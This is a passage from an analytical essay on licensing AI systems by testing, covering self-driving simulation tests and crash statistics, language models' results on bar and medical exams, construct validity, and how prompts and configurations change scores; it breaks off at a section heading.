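The Driving Intelligence Test is meant to find failures that nobody thought to list. The researchers simulate Mcity's streets and fill them with virtual drivers that behave like real ones, including sometimes failing to notice a car or a red light. The program being tested then drives laps through the simulation.

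Human drivers in Michigan crash only about three times per million miles, so a simulator that reproduced ordinary traffic would spend nearly all its time on uneventful driving. The researchers therefore use importance sampling, a statistical method that makes dangerous events happen more often and then gives each one less weight.

Suppose an oncoming driver in real traffic swerves into the car's lane on one lap in 100,000, and the car crashes half the time when this happens. Its true crash rate is one in 200,000 laps, so a 1,000-lap simulation with swerves at their real frequency would almost certainly show no crash. If the simulator instead produces a swerve on one lap in ten, 10,000 times the real frequency, the car meets about 100 swerves in 1,000 laps and crashes about 50 times. Counting each crash as one ten-thousandth of a crash corrects for the extra swerves and gives 0.005 crashes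 per 1,000 laps, or one in 200,000, which is the true rate.

In general, if p(x) is the probability of lap x in real traffic and q(x) is its probability in the altered simulation, the estimate from n laps is

crash rate per lap ≈ (1/n) × Σ c(x_i) × p(x_i)/q(x_i)

where c is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. The estimate is unbiased so long as the altered simulation can still produce every kind of lap that leads to a crash.

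At each moment, the simulator calculates a risk score for every nearby vehicle. It multiplies the chance that the driver makes each possible move by the chance that the move causes a crash, then adds the results. It picks the vehicle with the highest score and makes that driver's dangerous moves up to 3,000 times more likely, while everyone else drives normally. Caps keep the raised probability below 10% at intersections and 1% elsewhere.

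Over about 3,500 laps, Autoware crashed an estimated 3.01 times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The test also exposed faults that fixed scenarios would probably have missed. At one small roundabout, Autoware got stuck trying to plan a new path, but only when another vehicle encroached slightly from a particular relative position. The researchers reported the bug and the developers fixed it. Autoware also crashed repeatedly because it kept to its right of way against aggressive drivers. It was within the law each time, so Sivak and Schoettle's question about what should count as a pass matters in practice.

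The weighting corrects for the exaggeration, but not for mistakes in p(x), the model of ordinary traffic. If real drivers swerve five times as often as the model assumes, the estimated rate of that kind of crash will be a fifth of the true rate, no matter how many laps the car drives. The simulated human crash rate of 2.93 per million miles is very close to Michigan's actual 3.00, but the match is weaker evidence for the model than it appears because the researchers tuned the virtual drivers' errors to fit the state's crash records.

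The simulator also uses a model of a human driver to judge which moves are dangerous, so situations that only a machine would find difficult stay about as rare in the simulation as on the road. The researchers also gave Autoware the true position of every object, so it didn't have to detect anything with cameras or other sensors, and the test had no equivalent of a human candidate's eyesight test.

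### Maturity, and what a road test can screen out

Philip Koopman objects that a human licence depends on being 16 as well as on passing a test, and his objection applies even to a test as thorough as Mcity's. A 12-year-old who drives superbly and knows every rule still can't get even a learner's permit. Koopman connects the age requirement to maturity, which he says includes noticing that something isn't right, staying out of dangerous situations, getting the car to a safe state when a part fails, improvising, and making allowances for other drivers who are having a bad day. He thinks self-driving systems are especially bad at detecting when they can't interpret what is happening.

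Supporters of self-driving cars reply that software never drives drunk or distracted, and that a whole fleet can learn from one car's experience. Koopman accepts that this could make roads safer, but says a car can avoid people's stupid mistakes and still lack good judgement. In place of the requirement that a driver be 16, he proposes rigorous engineering. He argues that nobody can judge the quality of other life-critical software from an acceptance test without also looking at how the developers built it.

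Mcity's second test covers part of what Koopman calls maturity, since a car that avoids dangerous situations will crash less over a long trip. Improvisation is harder to test, because a developer can prepare for a strange event once an examiner has written it down and run it many times.

Liu makes a more modest claim for driving tests than the one Koopman attacks. *Self-driving cars should be required to pass a driver's test like humans* (Krisher, 2024) reports his view that a test would keep poorly performing vehicles off the road, as it does incompetent people, though no test could prevent every crash. He adds that a company ready for large-scale deployment should find a basic test easy. This limited claim seems right. A program that hits 26 of 33 pedestrians away from crosswalks should not be on a public road, and finding that out did not require a theory of maturity. Koopman himself says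 that a test can show a vehicle to be unsafe, but he and Liu disagree about what to conclude when a car passes.

### How much a clean record proves

Some of that can be settled with arithmetic. Suppose a car fails in a fraction p of the situations it meets. If trials are independent, and testers draw them at random from the situations the car will face, the probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

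(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Fifty passes out of fifty are therefore consistent with a failure rate as high as nearly 6%. A car that fails one situation in 17 still has about a 5% chance of passing all fifty. If the Tesla's ten passes were random draws, they would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 26%.

Mcity doesn't choose its cases at random, so these figures are only a guide to its results. A hard case may reveal more than a typical one about the skill it tests, but it gives no information about skills that aren't on the list. Similarly, a route that the applicant chose gives no information about other kinds of streets. Even if the Prius had needed no help on its 22 km in Las Vegas, that result would have been consistent with one failure every 7 km or so on similar streets.

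By this reasoning, a human driving test also proves almost nothing on its own. It works because millions of people have passed similar tests, and the examiner only has to check that this candidate is like them. A new self-driving system has no such population to be compared with, so a short test has to provide far more of the evidence.

Fatal crashes are so rare that even a very long test provides little evidence about their rate. After m miles without a death, the upper bound on the death rate per mile is 3/m. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a US research organisation, applied this bound to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a self-driving fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25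 mph would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

A safe fleet could also easily fail this requirement. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and one five times safer would have a slightly better than even chance.

Bauranov reports that Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, had logged 200 million miles with two fatalities by February 2026. That is 1.0 death per 100 million miles, compared with 1.1 for all US traffic in 2025. But with only two deaths, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.12 to 3.6 per 100 million miles, so on this evidence alone Waymo's true rate could be about a ninth of the national average or three times it. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take nearly 100 deaths, or about 9 billion miles at the human rate, and the software would change many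 times over that distance. The comparison with the national rate is also rough, because Waymo operates in a few cities and the national rate covers every kind of road.

Less serious crashes are far more common, so differences in their rate show up sooner and more clearly. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re studied third-party insurance claims over 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving. According to Liu and McGuire in The Hill, the companies found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury. Waymo had an interest in the result, but the effect is large, and it is stronger evidence than any driving test could provide. Deaths may not fall by the same proportion, since fatal crashes may differ from less serious ones.

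A good average can also hide faults that human drivers rarely have. Eight months after the Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, a Waymo car hit a metal barrier, tried to pull over with the barrier hooked to it, and scraped five parked vehicles. Bauranov found that in the two years after the Cruise crash, robotaxis kept moving after hitting cyclists, pedestrians and pets, and that Waymo cars illegally passed stopped school buses more than 20 times in one school year.

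Testers could detect any of these faults without billions of miles of driving. Once someone had thought of it, a tester with a school bus and a car park could check for one of them in a morning. Bauranov proposes that when one company's cars show a dangerous behaviour, the US road safety regulator should be able to make every other company test for it and fix it by a deadline. The exam would then grow as new mistakes were found, and so could come to sample the work of driving as well as the human test does.

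### Approval by safety case

Most governments writing rules for self-driving cars have chosen not to rely on a driving test. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. The rules require a car to perform at least as well as a competent human driver (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026).

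The manufacturer has to demonstrate this in a safety case, which consists of claims, arguments and evidence, like the dependability cases in the IDA framework. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the evidence should come from simulation, test tracks and public roads, and the manufacturer must also run a safety management system covering how it develops and maintains the car. An authority reviews the case and audits whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. After approval, the manufacturer has to monitor its cars and report significant safety events. A UN session record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) notes that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

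This largely answers Koopman's objection, because the authority examines how the company engineered the car as well as how it drives. It also provides for monitoring in service, which is needed because no manufacturer can show before launch that its new car kills fewer people than human drivers do. However, the company assembles most of the evidence itself and may leave something out, as Cruise did when it omitted the dragging from its crash report. An independent test such as Mcity's would give the authority at least some results that the company hadn't produced.

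The rules are not yet binding. A notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July gives countries six months to object to Regulation No. 185. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it will enter into force around the end of January 2027 in the countries that apply it, which are expected to include the EU's members and Japan. The United States and China take part under a separate agreement, and each will decide whether to adopt a parallel text.

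Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 separates the vehicle from the driving more explicitly. Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) describes the Act's three layers: type approval checks the vehicle against technical standards, authorisation assesses whether it can drive safely and legally without a driver, and regulators keep powers over it once it is in use.

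Ministers will use a statement of safety principles to help decide which self-driving vehicles to authorise. The statement was still in draft when a public consultation opened in June 2026. ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) lists what the draft covers, including traffic rules, vehicle control, anticipating hazards, adapting to weather and protecting vulnerable road users. Most of this would be familiar to a driving examiner. Unlike an examiner, the transport secretary must also assess every year how self-driving vehicles perform, according to the UK government's *Automated Vehicles*.

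The authorisation scheme is not running yet. Full implementation is expected in the second half of 2027, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. Permits for driverless passenger services have been available since 15 May 2026, but London's first robotaxi service didn't use one. Its cars run on software from the British company Wayve and take bookings through Uber. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, explains that they are licensed as ordinary private hire vehicles, so the law requires a human driver on every trip.

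## Written exams: whether a pass means the same for a model as for a person

In simulation, the driving program Autoware stopped for every pedestrian at a crosswalk but hit most of those who crossed elsewhere, a combination that no examiner of human drivers would expect. Written exams raise the same problem. Language models now pass many of the exams that doctors and lawyers take, often with higher marks than most human candidates, but the value of those passes depends on premise 2, that a pass predicts performance on work the test did not include.

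### What a score stands for

Noever and Ciolino (2023), in *Evaluating AI Vocational Skills Through Professional Testing*, gave early OpenAI models multiple-choice questions for 1,149 professional certifications. GPT-3 passed 39% of them without preparation. GPT-3.5, which cannot taste, passed exams in wine and beer tasting. GPT-4 passed all 41 aviation exams in the set.

A written wine exam tests knowledge of subjects such as grapes and regions. People who know these subjects have usually tasted a lot of wine, so a person's score is a fair guide to their palate as well as their memory. The score gives no information about the palate of a candidate that learned about wine only by reading.

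Construct validity is the degree to which a test score reflects the ability examiners want to measure. As the wine paper illustrates, it depends on who takes the test as well as on the questions. Margolis and colleagues discuss the validity of licensing exams using a framework in which one step is "extrapolation", the inference from exam performance to performance in practice. Schooling and supervised work help support that inference for human candidates, but a model has been through neither.

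A related idea, measurement invariance, concerns comparisons between groups. A test is invariant across two groups if candidates of equal ability have the same chance of each result, whichever group they belong to. If θ is ability, g is the group and x is the result, then

P(x | θ, g) = P(x | θ)

If an exam doesn't measure ability in the same way for two groups, candidates with the same score may differ in ability. Exam boards can check for this between groups of people, such as native and non-native speakers, by taking candidates with similar total scores and looking for questions that one group misses more often. A board could do the same with a model, but it would need the answers to individual questions as well as the total.

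Suppose that a doctor and a model sit the same 100 questions and each gets 80 right. The numbers below are invented.

| Kind of case | Questions | Doctor correct | Model correct | Share of clinic patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common illness, typical symptoms | 60 | 58 | 60 | 90% |
| Rare disease | 20 | 4 | 19 | 1% |
| Typical symptoms, but one detail changes the answer | 20 | 18 | 1 | 9% |

In this clinic the doctor would be right about 95% of the time and the model about 91%, so the model would make nearly twice as many mistakes. In a centre for rare diseases, the model would do better than the doctor.

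The two are also likely to make different mistakes on cases outside the exam. The doctor mostly misses rare diseases, and may well recognise an unfamiliar case and refer the patient to a specialist. The model misses details that overturn the obvious answer, and will probably also miss them in illnesses the exam left out. An examiner who knew about this weakness could mark those 20 questions separately. But few people who do so well on the other 80 would get 19 of them wrong, so the writers of human exams have had little reason to look for the weakness.

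### GPT-4 and the bar exam

The best-known claim of this kind dates from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and announced that it had scored in about the top 10% on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. Half the exam's marks are for multiple-choice questions and half for written work.

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that GPT-4's reported percentile matched charts from the February sitting of the Illinois bar exam. Most people who sit in February have already failed in July, and they score much lower than first-time candidates. GPT-4's score was at about the 68th percentile among July candidates and, by Martínez's estimate, the 62nd among first-time candidates. Among people who had passed, it was slightly below the middle overall and at about the 15th percentile on the written half. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice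 score but questioned how the original researchers had graded the essays. Those researchers reject his conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*.

For licensing, GPT-4's overall percentile is less important than the gap between its scores on the two halves of the exam. A licensing authority only needs to know whether a candidate passed, and GPT-4 did. But among people who had passed, it was at about the 69th percentile on the multiple-choice half and the 15th on the written half. The two halves seem to have measured different things in GPT-4, and a lawyer's work is closer to the written half.

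Martínez also points out that people sit the exam without books, whereas a model has absorbed so much text in training that its exam is effectively "open-book". This isn't necessarily unfair, since the model will have the same memory on the job. It becomes a problem if examiners take good recall as a sign that the model can also apply what it recalls. That inference is more reasonable for a person, since someone who can recite the rules of evidence has probably spent years learning to apply them.

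### Scores since then

Models have since become much better at multiple-choice exams. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports that four leading models from 2025 scored between 95.6% (Grok-4) and 97.2% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) on 793 questions from Japan's medical licensing exam. The differences between them were not statistically significant. When every candidate scores about 96% on an exam, an authority can no longer use it to choose between them.

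Descrybe's *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini* (2026) gives results for a 200-question practice US bar exam. ChatGPT 5.2 got 93.5% right, Gemini 3 Pro 92% and Claude Opus 4.5 88.5%. Descrybe sells a legal AI system that it says got every question right. It concedes that the questions may have been in the training data of any of the systems.

The wrong answers are more informative than the scores. Of the 52 wrong answers from the three general models, 49 were stated with no sign of doubt. A supervisor who relies on junior lawyers to say when they are unsure would have had almost no warning. Descrybe describes the models' errors as largely non-overlapping, but 11 of the 200 questions were answered wrongly by two or more models. If the errors had been unrelated, there would have been only about four such questions. Using one model to check another would therefore catch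 many errors, though fewer than if the models failed independently.

Smaller models can score close enough to a pass mark for chance to affect the result. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) reports how an open model that can run on a single graphics card did on the multiple-choice part of Japan's bar exam. With access to a legal search system, it scored 104 out of 175 on the 2026 paper, where the pass mark was 99 and human candidates averaged 118. But the same system's scores varied by 10 to 16 points between runs, so a system like this could pass on one run and fail on the next. Human scores vary too, but an authority can give a model the same paper many times and use the average.

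Results on exams that require written answers are more mixed. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the top human scorers on Indian multiple-choice law exams by 14 to 25 points on average. But when five graders marked its written answers and a human candidate's on three exam papers, all five gave the human the higher total. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared eight models with 42 students on essays from Thailand's bar exam, where a conventional pass is 15 out of 30. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 20 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 16, but the other five scored between 8 and 12. About a third of the students passed.

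American law teachers have been more impressed. Blair-Stanek, Gifford and colleagues (2025), in *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)*, graded OpenAI's o3 on the same curve as their students at the University of Maryland, and it earned three A+s. Three semesters earlier, an older model's grades had ranged from B+ to D. Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026), in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, had sixteen law professors write answers to 40 questions that contracts students might ask, then compare human and AI answers without knowing which was which. In 2,918 comparisons, the professors preferred the AI answer about 75% of the time. This is good evidence that models can write well about law when a question has no single right answer, although answering a student's question is only a small part of a lawyer's job.

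### Changing the questions

One way to find out what an exam score depends on is to change a question without changing the medicine it tests. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a widely used set drawn from medical licensing exams, and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of the questions. The researchers then gave six models both versions of those 68 and asked the models to reason step by step.

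If a model had worked out the right treatment and found it missing from the list, it should have chosen the new option. All six did worse:

| Model | Original questions | Altered questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 84% |
| o3-mini | 96% | 79% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 43% |

The scores of the other three models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, fell by 26 to 37 percentage points. Bedi and colleagues conclude that models rely partly on familiar question-and-answer patterns, and that clinical uses should stay under human oversight until the models can handle unfamiliar ones.

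The altered questions may be harder for everyone, though. A candidate who half-remembers the right treatment can recognise it in a list, but choosing "none" requires confidence that every other option is wrong. The study included no doctors, so it can't show how much further the models' scores fell than people's would have. It does show that the original scores overstated what the models could do without a familiar answer to pick.

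Scores also fell by very different amounts for models that had done similarly well on the original questions. DeepSeek-R1 and another model both got 63 of the 68 original questions right, but on the altered versions DeepSeek-R1 got 57 right and the other model got 40. An authority that looked only at the original exam would have given the two the same mark.

### Taking away the picture

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Microsoft researchers Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) made a more varied set of changes to questions that combine text with medical images. They tested six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on question sets that included two from the medical journals NEJM and JAMA.

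Removing the images lowered GPT-5's score from 81% to 68% on the NEJM questions, but only from 87% to 83% on the JAMA questions. Much of its apparent skill with images was therefore skill with text. The NEJM questions were the better test of reading images, but the scores with images couldn't have shown this because they were high on both sets.

The researchers then picked out 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer properly without the image. Each had five options, so random guessing would score 20%. GPT-5 scored 66% with the images and 38% without them. GPT-4o scored 3% without them, the lowest of any model, because it usually refused to answer. Ordinary exam marking gave it no credit for refusing, even though that is the right response when the image is missing.

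To find out how GPT-5 was guessing, Gu and colleagues changed the answer options. Without the image, shuffling the options cut its score from 38% to 32%. Replacing all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions cut it to 20%, no better than chance. GPT-5 had evidently been picking up clues from how the original options related to each other. With the image, the irrelevant wrong options made the questions easier, and its score rose to 91%.

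In the most direct test of image reading, Gu and colleagues took 40 questions and replaced each image with one that matched a wrong option, making that option the right answer. They left the text unchanged. GPT-5 fell from 83% to 52% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 81% to 48%. They treat this as a sign of brittle shortcuts, and acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to read. But a model that ignored the images and repeated its old answers would have scored below 20%, so GPT-5 must have been responding to the new image in many cases.

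An audit of the models' explanations also found that some correct answers came with descriptions of features in an image the model had never received. An examiner who asks a human candidate to explain an answer normally learns something about how the candidate reached it, but a convincing explanation from these models was weaker evidence of how they reached theirs.

### Adding a real user

Exam questions give the candidate all the relevant facts in tidy medical language, but patients often don't know which facts are relevant. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters in a randomised study at the University of Oxford.

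Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday medical problems, revising each until they agreed on the right course of action, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned each to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. People in the control group could use any method they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website. Each group gave 600 responses, saying what care the patient needed and which conditions they based that choice on.

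Given the full scenario directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

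Information was lost both from user to model and from model to user. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important symptoms. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, and many users then left it out of their answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation. About a third of these were right, and users were not good at telling which. Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar messages, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

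Bean and colleagues then scored the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions to see whether exam scores would have predicted how well people did with the models. The exam scores were largely unrelated to people's results. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions about a condition while its users scored below 20%.

Simulated patients weren't a good substitute for the participants either. Patients simulated by GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 61% of cases, far more often than real people did. Their results only weakly predicted real users' results on the level of care, and didn't predict them at all on conditions. The simulated patients were also too consistent. Across ten repeats of the same scenario with the same model, they usually chose the right level of care either every time or never.

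The study is limited because its participants were imagining an illness, and somebody with real chest pain may describe it better or worse. It also had no group that could message a doctor, so the study could not measure how much of the gap a skilled human would have closed. A doctor would at least have known to ask about the symptoms that participants left out. Medical schools teach that skill and residencies give new doctors years to practise it, which is partly why a written exam can leave it out for human candidates. An authority would have to test an assistant for this skill before licensing it for the public.

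### How well exams predict for people

Defenders of exams can reply that exams are imperfect for people too. Nobody expects a doctor's exam score to predict much about how that doctor will treat a particular patient. There is some evidence of a modest link between scores and patient outcomes. Norcini, Boulet and colleagues (2014), in *The relationship between licensing examination performance and the outcomes of care by international medical school graduates*, compared doctors' Step 2 scores with deaths among their heart attack and heart failure patients in Pennsylvania hospitals. A score 20 points higher, roughly one standard deviation, went with about a 4% lower risk of death.

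That study could include only doctors who had passed. People who fail can't treat patients, so nobody can measure how many deaths the exam prevents by keeping them out. Judging the exam by the 4% alone may therefore understate its value.

But the link was found among people with medical degrees and hospital training, and we can't assume it holds for software. If a model scores 40 points above the average doctor, it doesn't follow that its patients are 8% less likely to die. The relevant comparison is between models, to see whether those with higher scores do better work.

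Thomson Reuters, which sells legal software, has published figures that allow a rough check. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) compares ten large models on LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning questions, and on a benchmark of simulated legal work from the legal AI company Harvey. GLM 5.2 scored 82.9% on the questions and 84.6% on the simulated work. Snowdon, which Thomson Reuters helped develop, scored 82.8% on the questions but only 56.3% on the work. Across all ten models, the correlation between the two scores is about −0.3. Ten models are too few to show that the true correlation is negative, especially as their LegalBench scores all fall within eight points. Still, the LegalBench scores would have told a buyer almost nothing about which of these models was best at the simulated work.

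### Newer models and better exams

Newer models may also close the gaps. The systems in the Bedi and Oxford studies are now well behind the best available. In Bedi's results, the two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, held up best. Gu and colleagues found that newer generations did better even under their stress tests, though the gains were modest. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models will probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether people using those models will do any better.

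Progress on one kind of test doesn't guarantee progress on another. When the Maryland professors repeated their law school experiment in 2026, GPT-5.5 did not noticeably outperform the previous year's o3, as TaxProf Blog's *Is AI Law School Exam Performance Plateauing* (2026) reports. The sample was small, as the professors caution, and an A+ leaves little room for improvement.

Specific weaknesses such as the one Bedi and colleagues found will probably fade as developers train against them. A more lasting problem is that a new model may have weaknesses nobody has thought to test. Human candidates in 2026 have much the same weaknesses as those in 2016, so examiners can reuse what they know about them. For each new model, examiners have to repeat some of the work of finding weaknesses.

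Another response is to build better exams, as the legal profession is already doing for people. According to NCBE (2026), which writes the US bar exam, ten jurisdictions gave its new NextGen version in July 2026, and the rest of the country is due to follow over the next two years. NextGen puts more emphasis on practical skills such as advising clients. The obvious equivalent for AI is to test with simulated clients or patients, but the Oxford results show that simulated patients can be much easier to help than real ones.

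Testing with real people need not be expensive. The Oxford team paid participants £2.25 each, or about £3,000 in all. Staff time would have cost far more, but a regulator could afford to run such a trial for any system that millions of people might use. Such a trial would be a better basis for a licence, including any proposed for clinical AI, than a pass mark borrowed from the doctors' exam.

### Predicting results from an ability profile

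A trial with users still covers only the tasks in it. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) have tried to make test results more useful for predicting performance on untested tasks.

The researchers started with 18 scales. Most describe general abilities, such as logical reasoning or picking out relevant information, and five cover areas of knowledge. Each scale has a written guide for rating how much a question demands, from 0 (none) to 5 or more. The researchers had GPT-4o apply the guides to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, after checking its ratings against those of five people. They then tested 15 models on the questions.

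A model's ability on each scale is measured by plotting how often it succeeds as the demand rises. Its ability is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time. One small DeepSeek model had a quantitative reasoning ability of 4.5. It answered 90.5% of questions correctly on GSM8K, whose typical question has a demand of 2 on that scale, and 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH, where typical demands on the reasoning scales are 4 or 5. Both benchmarks are supposed to test mathematical reasoning, so the scores look contradictory unless we consider how demanding each benchmark is.

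Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to examine construct validity directly. A good test of an ability should have questions that require many different levels of that ability and little else. None of the 20 benchmarks met both conditions. One benchmark intended to test medical calculation mainly tested whether a model could find the right details in a long text.

The researchers trained a simple statistical predictor of results on the demand ratings and each AI model's past successes and failures. They measured its accuracy by AUROC, the probability that, given one question the AI model got right and one it got wrong, the predictor rated the model as more likely to succeed on the first. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. The average was 0.84 on questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks the predictor had not seen, and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. Microsoft's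 *ADeLe*, a summary of the work, reports about 88% "accuracy" for some models. That appears to be the AUROC for those models on familiar tasks, which is not the percentage of predictions that were correct.

The predictor based on demand ratings did as well on familiar tasks as a language model fine-tuned to make the same predictions. On new tasks and new benchmarks, it beat both alternatives the team tried. It did much better throughout than a model's average score, which can't distinguish one question from another. Its predicted probabilities were close to the actual success rates, with an average error of about four percentage points on new benchmarks.

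A licensing authority needs to know how many failures the predictor could catch and how many correct responses it would flag in the process. Suppose the pharmacy uses it to decide which refill requests to send to a pharmacist, and wants to catch 90% of the requests the assistant would get wrong. If the predictor's ratings for successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.84 means that the pharmacist must also handle about 45% of the requests the assistant would have got right. At an AUROC of 0.75, it is about 63%. The assistant would still save some work, but much less than one would expect from its exam score.

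The predictor was also least reliable where an authority would most need it. In their 2025 preprint, Zhou and colleagues report that moving to new benchmarks lowered its AUROC by 0.05 to 0.11 for reasoning models and by 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. They attribute this partly to a shortage of questions hard enough to make the best models fail. The scales don't yet cover images or robotics, and all the results come from benchmark questions. An authority could test the method on refill requests by rating a few thousand real ones, predicting which the assistant would get wrong, and having pharmacists check the predictions.

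## One model under different prompts, tools and test settings

A predictor trained on a model's past answers is only useful if the model still runs as it did when it gave those answers. This is premise 3, that the system in use is the one the authority tested. The premise can fail even if the model's parameters never change. A pharmacy that edits its system prompt, connects a new database or pays for less computing is running a different configuration from the one the authority tested.

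### A score belongs to a configuration

Developers already sell one model as several products. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 calls them "two configurations" of the same model. Fable is available for general use and has extra safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, so the two could get very different marks on an exam in either subject.

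A test score for Claude Fable 5 can include answers from another model. When Fable 5's safeguards flag a request, the system can pass it to Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2026), which compares models on standard tests, recorded this in about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when Opus answered the questions it refused, but fell significantly when evaluators counted refusals as failures. Both methods are defensible. A buyer whose users will also get Opus's answers needs the combined score, while a buyer who plans to switch the fallback off needs the score that counts refusals as failures.

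### Wording and layout

The best-known evidence that small changes to a prompt matter comes from older models. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the layout of prompts, such as capital letters, line breaks and punctuation. On one task, removing the colons after the words "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4% to 83%. For the largest version of Meta's Llama 2, the gap between the best and worst layouts reached 88 percentage points on one task. GPT-3.5 was steadier, with a gap of 6.4 points on the median task across 320 layouts, although the gap reached 56 points on one task.

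Part of this sensitivity came from the grading. Sclar and colleagues gave credit if the model ranked the expected answer above the other options, or if its reply began with the expected answer. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared this kind of rigid scoring with scoring by a second language model, which judged whether each reply meant the same as the correct answer. They tested seven models with 12 differently worded prompts. On one set of science questions, the standard deviation of Google's Gemma 2's score across prompts was 28 points with rigid scoring and 0.5 points with the judge. Human graders largely agreed with the judge. Much of the apparent instability therefore came from what the Institute for Defense Analyses calls the "grader". An authority would have to specify its grader as carefully as its questions.

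Small models can still lose accuracy when the prompt changes. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested open models small enough to run on a single graphics card. Five of them lost 6 to 47 points of accuracy on simple sorting tasks, such as assigning a news item to a topic, when the instruction was moved away from the sentence it applied to. The same change made little difference on harder reasoning questions. Larger models were not reliably more stable. On the task of judging whether film reviews were positive, one model's accuracy varied by 8 points across prompts, while that of a model nearly twice as large varied by 50. A pharmacy that runs a small model on its own computers would need to check how much the model's accuracy varies with the prompt.

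Large models are much steadier on exams. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight models 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test under three prompts. One asked only for the answer, another told the model to act as an expert tutor and follow a set method, and the third demanded a single letter. GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8% across the prompts, and Claude Opus 4 between 97.8% and 98.0%. Prompts had little room to raise scores this high, but they could have lowered them, and none did so noticeably.

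The improvement is smaller for agents, which carry out a task over many steps. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, 2026) tested 15 models, the newest being GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on simulated customer service and general research tasks. They reworded each task five ways without changing its meaning. Many models did worse on the reworded versions, and the newest were generally only modestly better than their predecessors. Oddly, when a tool failed or returned data in a new format, most agents handled it well.

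So sensitivity to wording has shrunk a great deal for large models answering exam questions, and less for small models and agents.

### Stable averages, unstable answers

A system's average accuracy can stay the same even when many of its answers change. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), rewording questions about slides of human tissue had no detectable effect on the accuracy of any of the four systems tested, but it changed between 8% and 23% of the individual answers. Similarly, human graders in the study by Hua and colleagues found that on 73% of questions, a model was either right under all 12 prompts or wrong under all 12. On the other 27%, whether it was right depended on the prompt.

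Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, traced the sources of this variation in four open models. On average, 54% of it came from the interaction between the wording and the question. A wording that helped with one question hurt with another, and one wording was rarely the best or worst on every question. An authority that found the prompt with the lowest average score would still not have found the worst prompt for each patient.

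Two pharmacy patients with the same problem could get different answers from the assistant because they phrased it differently. The exam score would not show this if as many answers changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong. To detect this, an authority would have to ask each question in several ways and report how often the answers agreed.

### How many prompts would fail

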